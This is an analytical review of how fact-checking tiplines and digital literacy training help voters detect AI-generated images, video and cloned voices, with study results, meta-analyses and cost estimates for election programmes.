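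The comparison between cloned audio and deepfakes depends partly on labels. Raina classed videos that paired an AI voice with conventionally edited pictures as "cheapfakes", while the Deepfakes Analysis Unit's *Who are we?* lists voice cloning as an example of a deepfake. Some of the material was comic, such as politicians appearing to speak lines from Bollywood films, so the hundreds of files were not necessarily all attempts to deceive voters. The unit did not include still images in its total.

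There is no good data series for the period since then. Neither Raina nor Tattle gives a turnaround time or a yearly number of submissions. In March 2026, Tattle wrote that it had taken the unit's records from several sources with mismatched fields and organised them for public release. The records could show how often the same fake returned and how AI manipulation changed between elections.

Figures from BOOM, one of the DAU's partners, offer a partial substitute. BOOM published 108 AI-related fact-checks in 2024 and 219 in 2025, and their share of its output rose from 8.35% to 20.5%. The share rose faster than the number because BOOM debunked fewer items overall. Judging by these percentages, its total fell from about 1,290 to about 1,070. The subjects in 2025 included military leaders and news anchors as well as politicians. Like Lupa's figures from Brazil, these do not measure what voters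 received, and they cover all topics, not only elections.

### What users submit, and how early

The best measurements of tiplines come from older elections and mostly concern text and images. In 2019, Kazemi and colleagues compared submissions to the Checkpoint tipline with messages in large public WhatsApp groups. The tipline had received about 88,000 texts and 34,655 different images.

The tipline received 67% of the images that people shared at least 100 times in the public groups, but only 23% of the texts shared that often. Fact-checkers working without tips did even worse on texts. Their published checks matched just 12 of 119 groups of viral texts, probably because they looked for rumours mainly on Facebook and Twitter.

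The tipline also received around 80% of the most-shared tenth of images before they appeared in the public groups, but the researchers could not see how long an image had already circulated in private chats. Only a quarter of the sets of similar images sent to the tipline matched anything in the public groups, so much of the rest probably came from private conversations.

One rumour told people whose names were missing from the electoral roll to demand a "challenge vote", and claimed that a polling station would have to hold its vote again if "tender votes" exceeded 14%. Users sent this rumour to the tipline 2,121 times, in five languages. An election commission that had watched the tipline could have answered it publicly without knowing which groups had received it.

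The evidence from the 2021 state elections is less favourable. Shahi and Hale analysed 580 text claims that 451 people had sent to six fact-checking organisations between March and May. Only a quarter concerned elections, partly because India was having a severe COVID-19 wave. Some users misunderstood the service and asked for the capital of India or wanted somebody to talk to.

The fact-checkers gave no verdict on 384 claims, about two thirds of the total, because the claims were out of scope or they could not find enough information. Of the 196 claims that received a verdict, 138 were false or partly false and 58 were true. Confirming a true message is also useful, and may matter as much as a warning when a voter doubts a real notice about polling hours.

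Only English, Hindi and Telugu had more than 100 checked claims each in the sample, and none of these is the main language of any of the five regions that voted. Shahi and Hale describe the number of checked claims in other regional languages as negligible, and they cite a study of rural India titled *"Fact-checks are for the top 0.1%"*. A fast tipline in Hindi might have been of little use to a voter in Tamil Nadu or West Bengal who received a cloned voice in the local language.

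### Getting the verdict back to the group

The 2021 fact-checks took an average of 2.9 days from the first submission of a claim, although the averages for the three languages imply a figure closer to 2.6. Around 94% were ready within four days. That is fast enough for a rumour that circulates all month, but too slow for a recording that appears the night before the vote, unless it closely resembles one the tipline already has on file. The 2021 figures cover only text, and audio analysis may take longer.

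Much of the sharing happens before anyone sends the item to a tipline. In 2019, only 38.9% of the shares of matched images in public groups, and 32% of the shares of texts, came after the item reached the tipline. The figure for images is surprisingly low, given that most of the popular images reached the tipline before the groups. A few heavily shared images had probably been circulating for weeks, since about a tenth of the matched images had appeared in the groups more than a month before they reached the tipline. Suppose an image is shared 61 times before submission and 39 times after. If half of those 39 shares happen while fact-checkers are working, even a perfect verdict can prevent only about 20, and only if it reaches the people doing the sharing.

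The tipline's verdict usually doesn't reach the other people who received the message, because it goes only to the person who asked and the tipline's staff can't tell who else received the fake. Unless that person posts the verdict in the group, other members may go on believing the fake. Posting it means contradicting whoever shared the fake, which is the same awkwardness that keeps relatives quiet. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit (DAU) also publishes its reports online, but people have to look for them.

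Few people submit anything to tiplines. During Brazil's 2022 election, roughly one registered voter in 10,000 contacted the fact-checkers' tiplines, not counting the electoral court's chatbot. Tiplines protect everyone else mainly by helping fact-checkers learn what is circulating.

Software could also warn people who have never heard of tiplines. Kazemi and colleagues discuss a system in which WhatsApp would keep a list of digital fingerprints of debunked images. Each phone would compare incoming pictures with the list, without revealing anyone's messages to the company, and warn the user if one matched. They estimate that this could identify up to 40% of misinformation shares in public groups. The estimate assumes that each item is checked as soon as somebody submits it, so delays would lower the figure. The system would also miss newly generated fakes, whose fingerprints would not be on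 the list. Shahi and Hale suggest a voluntary version that users could install like anti-virus software.

No published randomised trial seems to show that teaching people to use a tipline changes what they believe or forward. The fact-checking lesson in the Lahore deepfake trial comes closest, but its results are not public. In the South African experiment, Africa Check received extra requests, but that does not show that people believed the answers or passed them on. A useful trial would randomly assign whole WhatsApp groups to the training, because most of any benefit would go to members who never contact the tipline and only read its verdict when someone else posts it.

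## Teaching people to spot AI-generated images, video and voices

Most voters will judge a suspicious recording for themselves rather than send it to a tipline. One popular kind of digital literacy training tries to improve that judgement by teaching people about artefacts, the flaws AI generators leave, such as merged fingers, impossible shadows and garbled lettering. Unlike most of the training tested in India, Africa and Brazil, these lessons deal directly with synthetic media. But researchers have tested them mainly on Americans, and have not measured what people do afterwards in a messaging app.

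### How well people do without training

People are only slightly better than chance at recognising recent AI video. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production watched 36 silent clips, half of them real and half made with 2025 tools, including Google's Veo 3. Participants classified 60% of the clips correctly, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 79% of the AI clips animated from a still image, but only 43% of those Veo 3 had generated from a written description. They also called 36% of the real clips AI-generated, so they suspected Veo 3 clips only slightly more often than real ones. The study used only six clips per method, which designers had picked as their best, so the exact ranking of the methods may not hold for other videos.

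Overall accuracy was similar in larger tests. For *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues showed everyday scenes to 973 American adults in November 2025, with AI versions made using Veo 3, OpenAI's Sora 2 and Midjourney. Participants got 62.5% right. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers correctly identified 60% of generated clips and 72% of real ones.

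Portraits can be much easier to judge. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 volunteers classified 85% of faces correctly, although the AI portraits came from leading generators of July 2025. On phones, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points for each extra year of age, so a 60-year-old would score about 18 points lower than a 30-year-old. On a computer, the gap would be about seven points. People read WhatsApp mainly on phones, so an average over all ages and devices probably overstates how well older voters would do there.

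Most studies find that people detect cloned voices with 60% to 80% accuracy, according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). Accuracy can be lower in realistic settings. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people sorting recordings of scam calls into human and AI voices were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Those who had already learned about phishing did little better, averaging 9.6 mistakes in 16 clips. A more worrying result for voters who hear a familiar candidate comes from a test cited in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), in which listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time.

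### Five short lessons compared

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2026) report the most informative test of training in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*. They randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short lessons or to no lesson, and analysed 1,112 of them after removing careless answers.

- **Text:** five written hints about faulty anatomy, an over-polished look, objects that could not work, wrong shadows or reflections, and scenes that make no cultural or historical sense.
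- **Pictures:** the same hints, each with an AI-generated image that showed the flaw.
- **Game:** the same hints and images, but with points for clicking on each flaw within 30 seconds.
- **Feedback:** ten images to classify, half of them real, with an immediate "right" or "wrong" but no hints.
- **Explanation:** a paragraph about how image generators work.

Everyone then judged ten fake and five real images and said whether they would share each one on social media. Two weeks later, 764 of them judged a second set. In each cell below, the first figure comes from just after the lesson and the second from two weeks later.

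| Lesson | Fake images recognised | Real images accepted | Recognised fakes they would still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% → 63.5% | 84.0% → 81.7% | 14.7% → 11.1% |
| Text | 68.8% → 68.1% | 83.0% → 81.0% | 8.9% → 10.9% |
| Pictures | 74.3% → 68.4% | 80.0% → 80.2% | 6.3% → 5.3% |
| Game | 65.7% → 61.5% | 81.4% → 82.7% | 7.7% → 8.6% |
| Feedback | 60.0% → 63.6% | 84.3% → 84.9% | 9.7% → 9.9% |
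| Explanation | 64.5% → 64.0% | 84.0% → 81.4% | 8.8% → 9.5% |

The picture lesson raised recognition of fakes by 13 percentage points, or about 0.6 SD, and the text lesson raised it by 7.5 points. The other three lessons had no detectable effect. The picture lesson's effect was larger than that of the four-month course in Bihar, which improved pupils' rejection of false health claims by 0.50 SD, but the picture lesson was tested only minutes afterward, with a test that closely resembled it.

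Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but the results are too imprecise to show this. After the picture lesson, acceptance of real images was four points lower than without a lesson, with a 98% confidence interval from a nine-point fall to a one-point rise. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that discernment improved by nine points, not 13.

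In the Lahore experiment, feedback on people's mistakes seemed to work slightly, but the interviewers also explained which signs gave each story away. Ten verdicts without an explanation did not help the Americans, which suggests that the explanations mattered more than the scores. The American feedback group still ended up the most confident, at 74 out of 100 compared with 68 for people who had no lesson, though chance could explain that difference.

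In the video test by Xue and colleagues, people who were more certain than their accuracy justified were more willing to send the clips to family or friends. People who rated their own AI literacy highly tended to be overconfident. These are only correlations, but they are a reason to measure confidence when testing a lesson.

After two weeks, the picture lesson's advantage had shrunk to about five points and the text lesson's to 4.5, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. In a preregistered repeat with another 600 Americans, the picture lesson added 12.6 points at first, and a statistically significant 8.6 points remained two weeks later. Combining the two studies gives a gain of roughly six points after two weeks, about half the original effect. In the repeat, the game also raised recognition of fakes by nine points, but it lowered acceptance of real images by 8.5 points,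 so people's discernment barely changed.

The fakes that had gone viral before the experiment are probably the best guide to what voters receive. Untrained people found these easier to spot than the other fakes, and the text lesson helped less with them, adding about five points compared with 11 for the rest. The picture lesson also appeared to help less with viral fakes, but that difference was statistically uncertain.

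The effect on sharing is even less certain. Without a lesson, people would have shared 25% of the fakes they took for real and 15% of those they recognised as fake. The picture lesson reduced sharing of recognised fakes to 6% but hardly changed sharing of the others. Given the recognition rates, people would share roughly 11% of all fakes after the lesson, compared with 19% without it. But Geissler and colleagues could no longer detect an effect two weeks later, and the repeat study found no reduction.

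They also asked only about social media. *Accuracy nudges are not effective against non-harmful deepfakes* (Rojas-Constain, 2024), an experiment with 525 Colombians, found that people were about twice as willing to share most content privately as publicly. A reminder to consider accuracy reduced their willingness to share a false headline about mpox, but not an AI-made video of a dog carrying a baby. People may not care whether a cute video is real, so this result is weak evidence about political deepfakes. But it suggests that people will sometimes forward a video even when they recognise it as fake.

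### Thirty minutes with an expert

A longer session with a teacher might do more than a few screens of hints. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested this in 2024 with 32 US government intelligence analysts. The analysts judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute online session taught by an expert, and then judged another 40. The expert covered the same five kinds of flaw as the American lessons, using 50 AI-generated images and seven real photographs. The expert used the real photographs to show that compression or poor focus can make an ordinary picture look odd, and warned the analysts not to rely on any single clue.

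Kamali and colleagues report that the training raised accuracy by nine percentage points from 72%, mainly because accuracy on real photographs rose by 14 points. The analysts probably improved, but both reported gains seem to come from the wrong comparison.

Half the analysts saw one set of images (set A) before the session and another (set B) afterwards, while the other half saw them in the opposite order. Accuracy rose by about one point in the first half and ten in the second, and the reported effect is the difference between the two. But both halves had the training, so subtracting one improvement from the other removes the effect of the training and mostly leaves the difference in difficulty between the two sets. The effect of the training is better measured by comparing trained and untrained analysts on the same set. The published estimates allow this calculation:

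| Images | Set A, untrained → trained | Set B, untrained → trained | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72% → 78% | 68% → 73% | about 5.5 points |
| Real photographs | 67% → 71% | 61% → 63% | about 3 points |
| AI-generated images | 78% → 87% | 77% → 84% | about 8 points |

On this reading, the gain was smaller than nine points and came mainly from recognising AI images. The researchers' separate signal detection analysis, which directly compares performance before and after the session, fits this. After the session, participants were clearly better at telling AI images from real ones. They were also slightly more inclined to answer "AI", though this shift was statistically uncertain.

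Even the smaller gain is useful, because the analysts did not get worse at recognizing real photographs. But no untrained group took the test twice, so practice may explain some of the gain, and nobody tested the analysts again later. They also worked on desktop computers and averaged 27 seconds per image, which is longer than most people spend looking at a picture from a relative.

### Lessons that increased suspicion

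Training people to spot AI-generated faces has more clearly led them to misjudge real ones. Kamali and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which lessons raised recognition of AI-generated faces by nearly 20 points but lowered accuracy on real faces by five. Two other face-training experiments, one of them on people exceptionally good at recognising faces, found the same trade-off.

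According to Geissler and colleagues, Chen and colleagues suspected that people became too suspicious because the training included no real faces. Someone who sees only fakes learns that strange teeth or blurred earrings are warning signs, but not how often these appear in real photographs.

Training people to recognize AI-generated voices has been less effective. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* cites a large experiment in which hearing examples of deepfakes beforehand improved detection only slightly. In 2023, Bhalli, Naqvi and colleagues spent 15 to 20 minutes teaching students at an American university to listen for unnatural pitch, pauses, breathing and consonants (*Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features*, 2024). Other classes only read an article about deepfakes. About a month later, accuracy had risen by one percentage point among the trained students,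 which is within the margin of error, and by four points among those who read the article.

The lesson made students less unsure, but they seem to have resolved their doubts mostly by answering "fake". Among clips they had been unsure about before the training, they later identified 85% of the fake ones but only about 20% of the real ones. The test had only four real clips out of 20, and the reading group only 32 students, so Bhalli and colleagues cannot show that reading is better than training. Still, their results give no evidence that a short lesson prepares people for a cloned voice.

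### How quickly visual clues go out of date

Teaching people to check hands, shadows and lettering helps only while generators get these things wrong. Once developers fix these errors, the lesson may even mislead, because someone who has learned that fakes have deformed hands may trust a fake with normal ones. The age of the images or recordings used in a test therefore matters as much as the score.

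| Study | Material people judged | Age of the AI material | Tested a lesson? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhalli and colleagues | Short voice clips from research collections | Collections and voice systems published by 2021 | Yes |
| Geissler and colleagues | Images from DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, and viral fakes | About 2024 | Yes |
| Kamali and colleagues | Images from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion | 2024 | Yes |
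| Kim and Kim | Portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | July 2025 | No |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Video from Veo 3, LTX Video and Wan VACE | 2025 | No |
| Xue and colleagues | Video from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney | 2025 | No |

All three studies that tested a lesson used AI material that is now about two years old or older, and only untrained people judged the 2025 material. None of the researchers taught people with examples from one generation of tools and then tested them on a later one. Someone could run that experiment cheaply by giving a new group the 2024 picture lesson, testing them on 2026 images and comparing them with people who had no lesson.

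Some indirect evidence suggests that clues become less useful as generators improve. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* reports listening tests in which people recognised 75% of fakes from an older type of voice generator but only 61% of those from commercial services such as ElevenLabs, which are also among the easiest to obtain. Flaws also differ between tools of the same age. Kim and Kim found portraits from ChatGPT-4o harder to recognise as fake than those from Imagen 3, although they made both sets in July 2025.

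Their high overall scores show that visual clues still existed then. But the clues phone users mentioned most often were a painting-like appearance, skin texture and intuition. People who looked at texture scored about four points higher than similar people who did not. Texture clues are harder to explain in a leaflet than "count the fingers", and developers can remove them too.

Geissler and colleagues argue that their lessons will stay useful because careful inspection does not depend on any particular generator, but their own results cast doubt on this. Explaining generally how AI makes images did not help, whereas pointing to specific flaws did, so people seem to have learned the flaws more than a lasting skill. The researchers also note that many propagandists use quick, cheap tools that still make mistakes. This is a better argument, but cheap tools improve too. Much of the misleading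 material on WhatsApp is also real footage with a false description, which has no AI flaws to find.

Trainers could update the examples before each election, but they would then have to reach the same people again. If about half the benefit disappears within two weeks, they would have to retrain them shortly before the vote.

### Whether lessons about source and context would last longer

Another approach is to teach voters to ask where a recording came from, whether anyone else has reported the event, and who would know if it were true. These questions apply however realistic the fake is.

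People rarely look for the source of an image or video unprompted. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied a year of discussions in a Reddit group whose members debate whether pictures and videos are real. Of 10,745 comments that gave a reason, about 70% mentioned something visible or audible, such as a distorted hand, while only 4% traced the item to its source. The group's rules against revealing answers may have lowered that figure. Yet 21% of the automatic summaries of whole discussions mentioned evidence about the source, so it seems that one person who found the original often influenced the group's conclusion. A WhatsApp group could also benefit if one member looked for the source and posted it.

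The summaries show what the group found persuasive, not whether it was right, and most of them concern items whose origin nobody confirmed. Source checks are also hard to do on forwarded messages and newly generated images. Kamali and colleagues cite research in which people who searched online to check false stories became more likely to believe them.

Teachers in Bihar encouraged people to find the right authority to ask. This habit is probably the most likely to last, because it does not require voters to decide whether a recorded voice is real. It works less well for a secret recording of a candidate, who has an obvious reason to deny it. No experiment has directly compared lessons on checking sources with lessons on spotting flaws, using synthetic media from a later period.

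### What happens when fakes are rare

Two thirds of the images in the American comparison were fake. Most images in a real chat are genuine, so a viewer who tends to call images fake would be wrong much more often there.

Suppose people receive 1,000 forwarded images, of which 20 are synthetic. That is 2%, or about twice the share Garimella reported for viral WhatsApp content in India in 2024. Without a lesson, participants in the main American study recognised 61.3% of fakes and wrongly called 16.0% of real images fake. After the picture lesson, the figures were 74.3% and 20.0%. If people judged the forwarded images at these rates, the results would be:

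| | No lesson | Picture lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images flagged, out of 20 | 12.3 | 14.9 |
| Genuine images flagged, out of 980 | 157 | 196 |
| All images flagged | 169 | 211 |
| Share of flagged images that are genuine | 93% | 93% |

After the lesson, people catch between two and three more fakes but also reject 39 more genuine images. With or without it, about 13 of every 14 images they reject are genuine.

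The increase in wrongly flagged images is statistically uncertain. If the lesson had no effect on how people judge real images, trained people would flag 172 images in total, and 91% of those would still be genuine. The repeat study gives almost the same result. Most flagged images are genuine mainly because there are so many genuine images to judge, rather than because of the lesson. For even half of the flagged images to be synthetic, trained people could wrongly flag no more than about 1.5% of real images, which is about a tenth of the lowest rate for any group in either study.

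If a higher share of the images were fake, fewer of the flags would be mistakes. With 200 synthetic images in the 1,000, 52% of those flagged after the lesson would be real. People in a chat may also be less suspicious than participants who have just heard that some images are fake. If so, they would wrongly reject fewer real images but miss more fakes.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what people do next. If they only pause before forwarding a holiday photograph, the harm is small. If they check every image they flag, the trained group has 42 more to check, nearly all of them genuine. The harm is most serious when people conclude that a real picture is fake.

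### Genuine evidence dismissed as fake

People seem to be growing more suspicious even without lessons. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* compares a listening game from 2021 with a larger one from 2026. Listeners recognised fakes about equally well in both (72.9% and 71.2%), but their accuracy on real recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. The players were volunteers, and the later game used newer collections of recordings, so a change in attitude may not fully explain the fall.

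The Reddit group shows a similar trend. It wrongly judged 55 of 166 real items to be AI-generated and missed 24 of 119 AI-generated ones. The odds of rejecting a real item rose by about 16% a month. Members had joined a group devoted to spotting AI, so they were probably more suspicious than most people. But reviewers of crisis videos also answered "generated" in 23% of their judgements on real clips, and people could make the same mistake with real footage of violence at a polling station.

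A politician caught on tape can claim that AI made the recording, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. Teaching people to look for flaws could make this excuse more convincing, because supporters can then point to a strange shadow or an unnatural pause. Genuine photographs can also appear flawed, since WhatsApp's compression can blur lettering and skin. Supporters have a reason to look for such flaws only when a recording embarrasses their own side.

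None of the experiments with these lessons tested whether they make voters more likely to reject genuine recordings that damage their own party, and the Lahore team's study of deepfake voices has no public results. To test this, researchers would need to show trained and untrained voters genuine and fake recordings of politicians from both sides, and report separately how often each group rejected the genuine ones that damaged their own party.

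The analysts' training suggests that including more real examples in the lessons might limit the harm, but this may not be enough on its own. After the American feedback lesson, which used equal numbers of real and fake images, people accepted real photographs as often as before but were no better at recognising fakes.

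## What the measured effects would mean for a whole electorate

Even a small benefit per person might be worthwhile if a programme reached tens of millions of voters. Estimating how many it would protect requires a realistic effect size, but meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, report much larger effects than most of the trials in India, Pakistan and Africa did.

### What the pooled experiments show

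*Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* combined 49 experiments with 81,155 people and found an average effect of 0.60 SD, with effects of 0.27 SD on belief in misinformation, 0.76 SD on discernment and 1.04 SD on sharing. *Can Media Literacy Intervention Improve Fake News Credibility Assessment?* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) pooled 33 studies and found that training improved people's assessments of fake news by 0.53 SD. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* reported short-term effects of 0.35 SD on how credible people found misleading content and 0.23 SD on their willingness to share it.

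These averages are probably too high for planning an election programme. The Kenyan text courses cut stated sharing of misleading posts by 17 percentage points, or about a third of a standard deviation, which is only a third of the pooled figure for sharing. Publication bias can produce a gap like this, because small studies give erratic results and the impressive ones are more likely to be published.

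*Combatting the Misinformation Crisis* (Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 80 experiments from peer-reviewed journals. Only 27.5% were preregistered, so for most, readers cannot check whether the published outcome was the one originally planned. About 81% measured outcomes immediately after the lesson, and only two experiments measured actual behaviour. Two thirds used North American or European participants.

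The same review shows that a meta-analysis's result can depend on which outcome it pools. People became better at recognising misinformation in 40 of 51 comparisons. But in the 19 comparisons that tested true items separately, people became worse at recognising them in ten and better in only two. Discernment still improved in nine of the eleven comparisons that measured it.

Publication bias can't explain all of the measured effects. *Combating misinformation* describes one study that tested nine kinds of intervention on 33,233 Americans in the same setting, and many of them improved discernment. Short lessons can therefore work in a survey, at least among Americans. Another problem is mistakes in how studies are pooled. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, examined a widely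 cited 2023 meta-analysis by several members of Lu's team. They concluded that at least 11 studies, which carried 36% of the weight in one of its main results, should not have been included. Their criticism does not extend to the team's 2024 paper on media literacy.

Two recent re-analyses also disagree about general scepticism. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* uses individual answers from 30 experiments with 30,530 people. Media literacy training and inoculation did not improve discernment, but made people more inclined to call items false. Financial incentives improved discernment without this side effect, which again suggests that motivation matters as well as skill.

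*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) used similar statistics on 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos improved discernment without increasing general scepticism. *Helping people spot misinformation* (Stafford) points out that all the data came from the meta-analysts' own research group. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as false items that were unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them would not correct it. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people notice manipulation when no survey question prompts them to look for it, and found that inoculation helped less in that situation.

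Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, have begun another re-analysis, which includes the Gaya visit and the written tips. In June 2025 they wrote that it was "not (yet) clear" how effective such interventions are.

### Nine trials with two interpretations

Reviewers also disagree about the record in poorer countries. Amar and colleagues write that every earlier media literacy trial there had a null result, citing a 2024 review by the political scientist Robert Blair and colleagues. Yet an evidence brief published by Democratic Erosion (2024), a partnership of researchers and practitioners, counts four successes among nine programmes. Blair co-wrote that brief as well.

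| Programme | Verdict in the brief | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Course for 470 Nigerian students, lasting six or eight weeks (accounts differ) | Positive | Students only, tested immediately |
| Five days of text messages, Kenya | Positive | Sharing of true posts also fell |
| Written tips, India, online | Positive | No detectable effect about three weeks later |
| Tips on Messenger, Kenya and Nigeria | Positive | Chance could explain the final estimate |
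| Video with or without feedback, Lahore | Mixed | The video alone had no detectable effect |
| Home visit, Gaya | Mixed | No average effect |
| Four online tips, 16 countries | Mixed | No effect in the poorer countries |
| Written tips, India, face to face | Null | Few participants used WhatsApp |
| Four-minute video, Côte d'Ivoire | Null | Participants were aged 18 to 30 |

Much of the disagreement comes from how reviewers classify results. A reviewer who looks only at average effects would move the Gaya visit and the 16-country tips from "mixed" to "null", and one who defines media literacy narrowly might leave out the Kenyan messages. Even so, "every" is too strong. Amar and colleagues themselves mention the gains among online Indians and treat the Nigerian course as a partial exception. However, none of the four successes is solid evidence of a lasting gain in discernment.

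The brief found that only one of four programmes tested both early and later had a lasting effect. This may be slightly too pessimistic, because it counts the effect of the Lahore feedback as having faded, although Ali and Qazi's estimate was no smaller on the second return visit. The brief also found no sign that intensive programmes worked better, and recommended cheap, short lessons just before elections. That advice predates the Bihar results, and the brief noted that nobody had yet tested the longest courses in use.

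### From a test score to a number of voters

Two large trials provide more cautious starting values than the pooled averages. A light programme might achieve 0.06 SD, as the South African fact-checks did, and an intensive one 0.3 SD, as the Bihar course did. For one fake that circulates during a campaign:

voters protected = electorate × share reached × share exposed to the fake × fall in the chance of believing it × persistence

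The formula takes a change in probability, so the effects, which are measured in standard deviations, have to be converted. If a share *q* of people would believe the fake, the standard deviation of that yes-or-no outcome is √(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is largest, at 0.5, when half would believe it. The two effects therefore equal at most 0.06 × 0.5 = 3 percentage points and 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 percentage points. If only a fifth would believe the fake, they equal 2.4 and 12 points.

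The maximum may be too high, because people's average scores on a long test vary less than their answers to a single question. The American picture lesson improved recognition of fakes by about 0.6 SD, which was only 13 points. At that rate, an improvement of 0.3 SD would be 6.5 points.

| Input | Light programme | Intensive programme | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electorate | 100 million | 100 million | Assumed |
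| Share reached who complete the programme | 20% | 1% | Assumed |
| Share exposed to the fake | 10% | 10% | Assumed |
| Fall in chance of believing it | 3 points | 15 points | Measured effect, converted at the maximum |
| Persistence | 50% | 80% | Assumed for the light programme; measured after four months in Bihar |
| **Voters protected** | **30,000** | **12,000** | |

The light programme protects more people than the intensive one because it reaches twenty times as many. But ten million voters receive the fake, and if half of them would believe it without training, the light programme prevents only 0.6% of those five million deceptions and the intensive one 0.24%. The light programme would prevent 3% if every voter completed it, and the intensive one would prevent 24%.

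Doubling any input doubles the result, so the inputs with the widest plausible ranges matter most. The next table shows how the result changes as each input varies on its own. The ranges are also assumptions, except those for the effect sizes and the persistence of the intensive programme, which come from the trials.

| Input changed | Light: range tried | Voters protected | Intensive: range tried | Voters protected |
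|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share reached | 1–50% | 1,500–75,000 | 0.1–10% | 1,200–120,000 |
| Share exposed | 1–30% | 3,000–90,000 | 1–30% | 1,200–36,000 |
| Fall in belief | 0–6.5 points | 0–65,000 | 6.5–15 points | 5,200–12,000 |
| Persistence | 0–100% | 0–60,000 | 50–100% | 7,500–15,000 |

The intensive programme's overall effect depends most on how many people it reaches. A government could improve the lessons considerably and still gain less than it would by teaching ten times as many people. The light programme's overall effect also depends heavily on reach, but its effect on belief could be zero, in which case teaching more people would not help.

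How long the effect lasts is also unknown. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a statement by American psychologists, says the effects of prebunking last a week or longer, and can last three months or more with brief reminders. *Interventions for combating COVID-19 misinformation* cites research on the Bad News game in which the benefit disappeared within two months unless researchers kept testing people, which gave them practice that ordinary voters would not get. *Rhyme or reason* (Dobber, Strikovic and Tulin, 2026) also notes how little is known about longer-term effects. If messages continued until polling day and the effect did not fade, the light programme's total would rise to 60,000.

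The formula leaves out some benefits. A lesson may help with many fakes, so it would prevent more deceptions as more fakes circulate. Trained people might forward less, or teach their relatives, as the Bihar pupils seem to have done. If every learner taught one other voter equally well, the totals would double.

The estimate also leaves out the harm of making people doubt genuine messages. If the light programme made people one percentage point less likely to believe a genuine notice about polling hours, and half the electorate received that notice, 50,000 people would wrongly doubt it, assuming the same reach and persistence. That is more than the 30,000 protected from the fake. A one-point change is far too small for most trials to detect.

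Preventing a false belief also doesn't necessarily change a vote. If one protected voter in twenty would otherwise have stayed at home or switched candidates, the programmes would affect 1,500 and 600 votes respectively. The true proportion may be lower, since people's political attitudes changed little when they went without WhatsApp media for weeks.

Such numbers can still matter in a close local race. In a constituency of 100,000 voters, if half complete the intensive course and half receive the fake, the course would protect 3,000 people, assuming the same effect and persistence. However, it is difficult to know early enough where to hold the classes.

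### Costs, teachers and time

Existing budgets are small for training a whole electorate. According to Democratic Erosion, UNESCO ran 26 media literacy programmes in 59 countries and regions in 2022 and 2023 for just under $5 million. That is about $85,000 per country or region, which would cover $5 payments like those in South Africa for about 17,000 people and nothing else.

Payments would also make up most of the cost of the light programme. Giving $5 to each of 20 million people would cost $100 million, or about $3,300 for every voter protected from the fake. Without payments, the programme would cost $2 million, or about $67 per protected voter, assuming the messages cost ten cents per person over the whole campaign. The South African results are too uncertain for a government to rely on this saving.

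Digital messages can reach people on this scale. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024) describes a randomised trial with 33 million Facebook users. The messages reminded people about accuracy on a public feed rather than teaching a course, so the trial is better evidence of reach than of lasting skill.

The main constraint on the intensive programme is the number of teachers. In Bihar, 50 teachers taught about 6,850 pupils over 14 weeks, or roughly 137 each. At that ratio, teaching a million adults at once would take about 7,300 teachers. A government that ran three rounds a year for two years would need only about 1,200, but the first learners would wait almost two years for the election, and researchers have tracked the effects for only four months. If each teacher cost $1,000 per round, another assumed figure, teaching alone would cost about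 $7 per learner and $600 per voter protected from the fake. Rooms, travel, recruitment and materials would be extra.

Adults would probably be harder to recruit than school pupils. Badrinathan told Stanford Social Innovation Review that government backing made parents want to send their children and encouraged pupils to take the classes seriously. Even with that backing, only about half of the pupils attended all four sessions. Adults with jobs and children have less time, and they would have to decide for themselves to attend.

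A universal school course would do little for an election next year, because it would reach the electorate slowly. If new voters make up 2% of the electorate each year, the course would need five years to reach a tenth of voters and 25 years to reach half. The political scientist John Marshall told the same magazine that in-school training has "the greatest potential I've seen" against misinformation, including future waves of it, and he may be right over a period of decades.

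### Who would be missed

The calculation assumes that trained people are as likely as anyone else to receive the fake. But the average age of participants was 27 in Gaya, 29 in Lahore and 28 in South Africa. Suppose a fake circulates mainly in older people's family groups, reaching a tenth of the electorate but only 2% of those who completed the light programme. The number protected would then fall from 30,000 to 6,000.

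Older people may well benefit if a programme reaches them. In the analysis of 30 experiments, older participants became better at telling true from false after a lesson, but also more inclined to call items false. The parents in Bihar improved without attending any classes. But an online course advertised on Facebook would not reach people who use the internet for little besides opening family messages.

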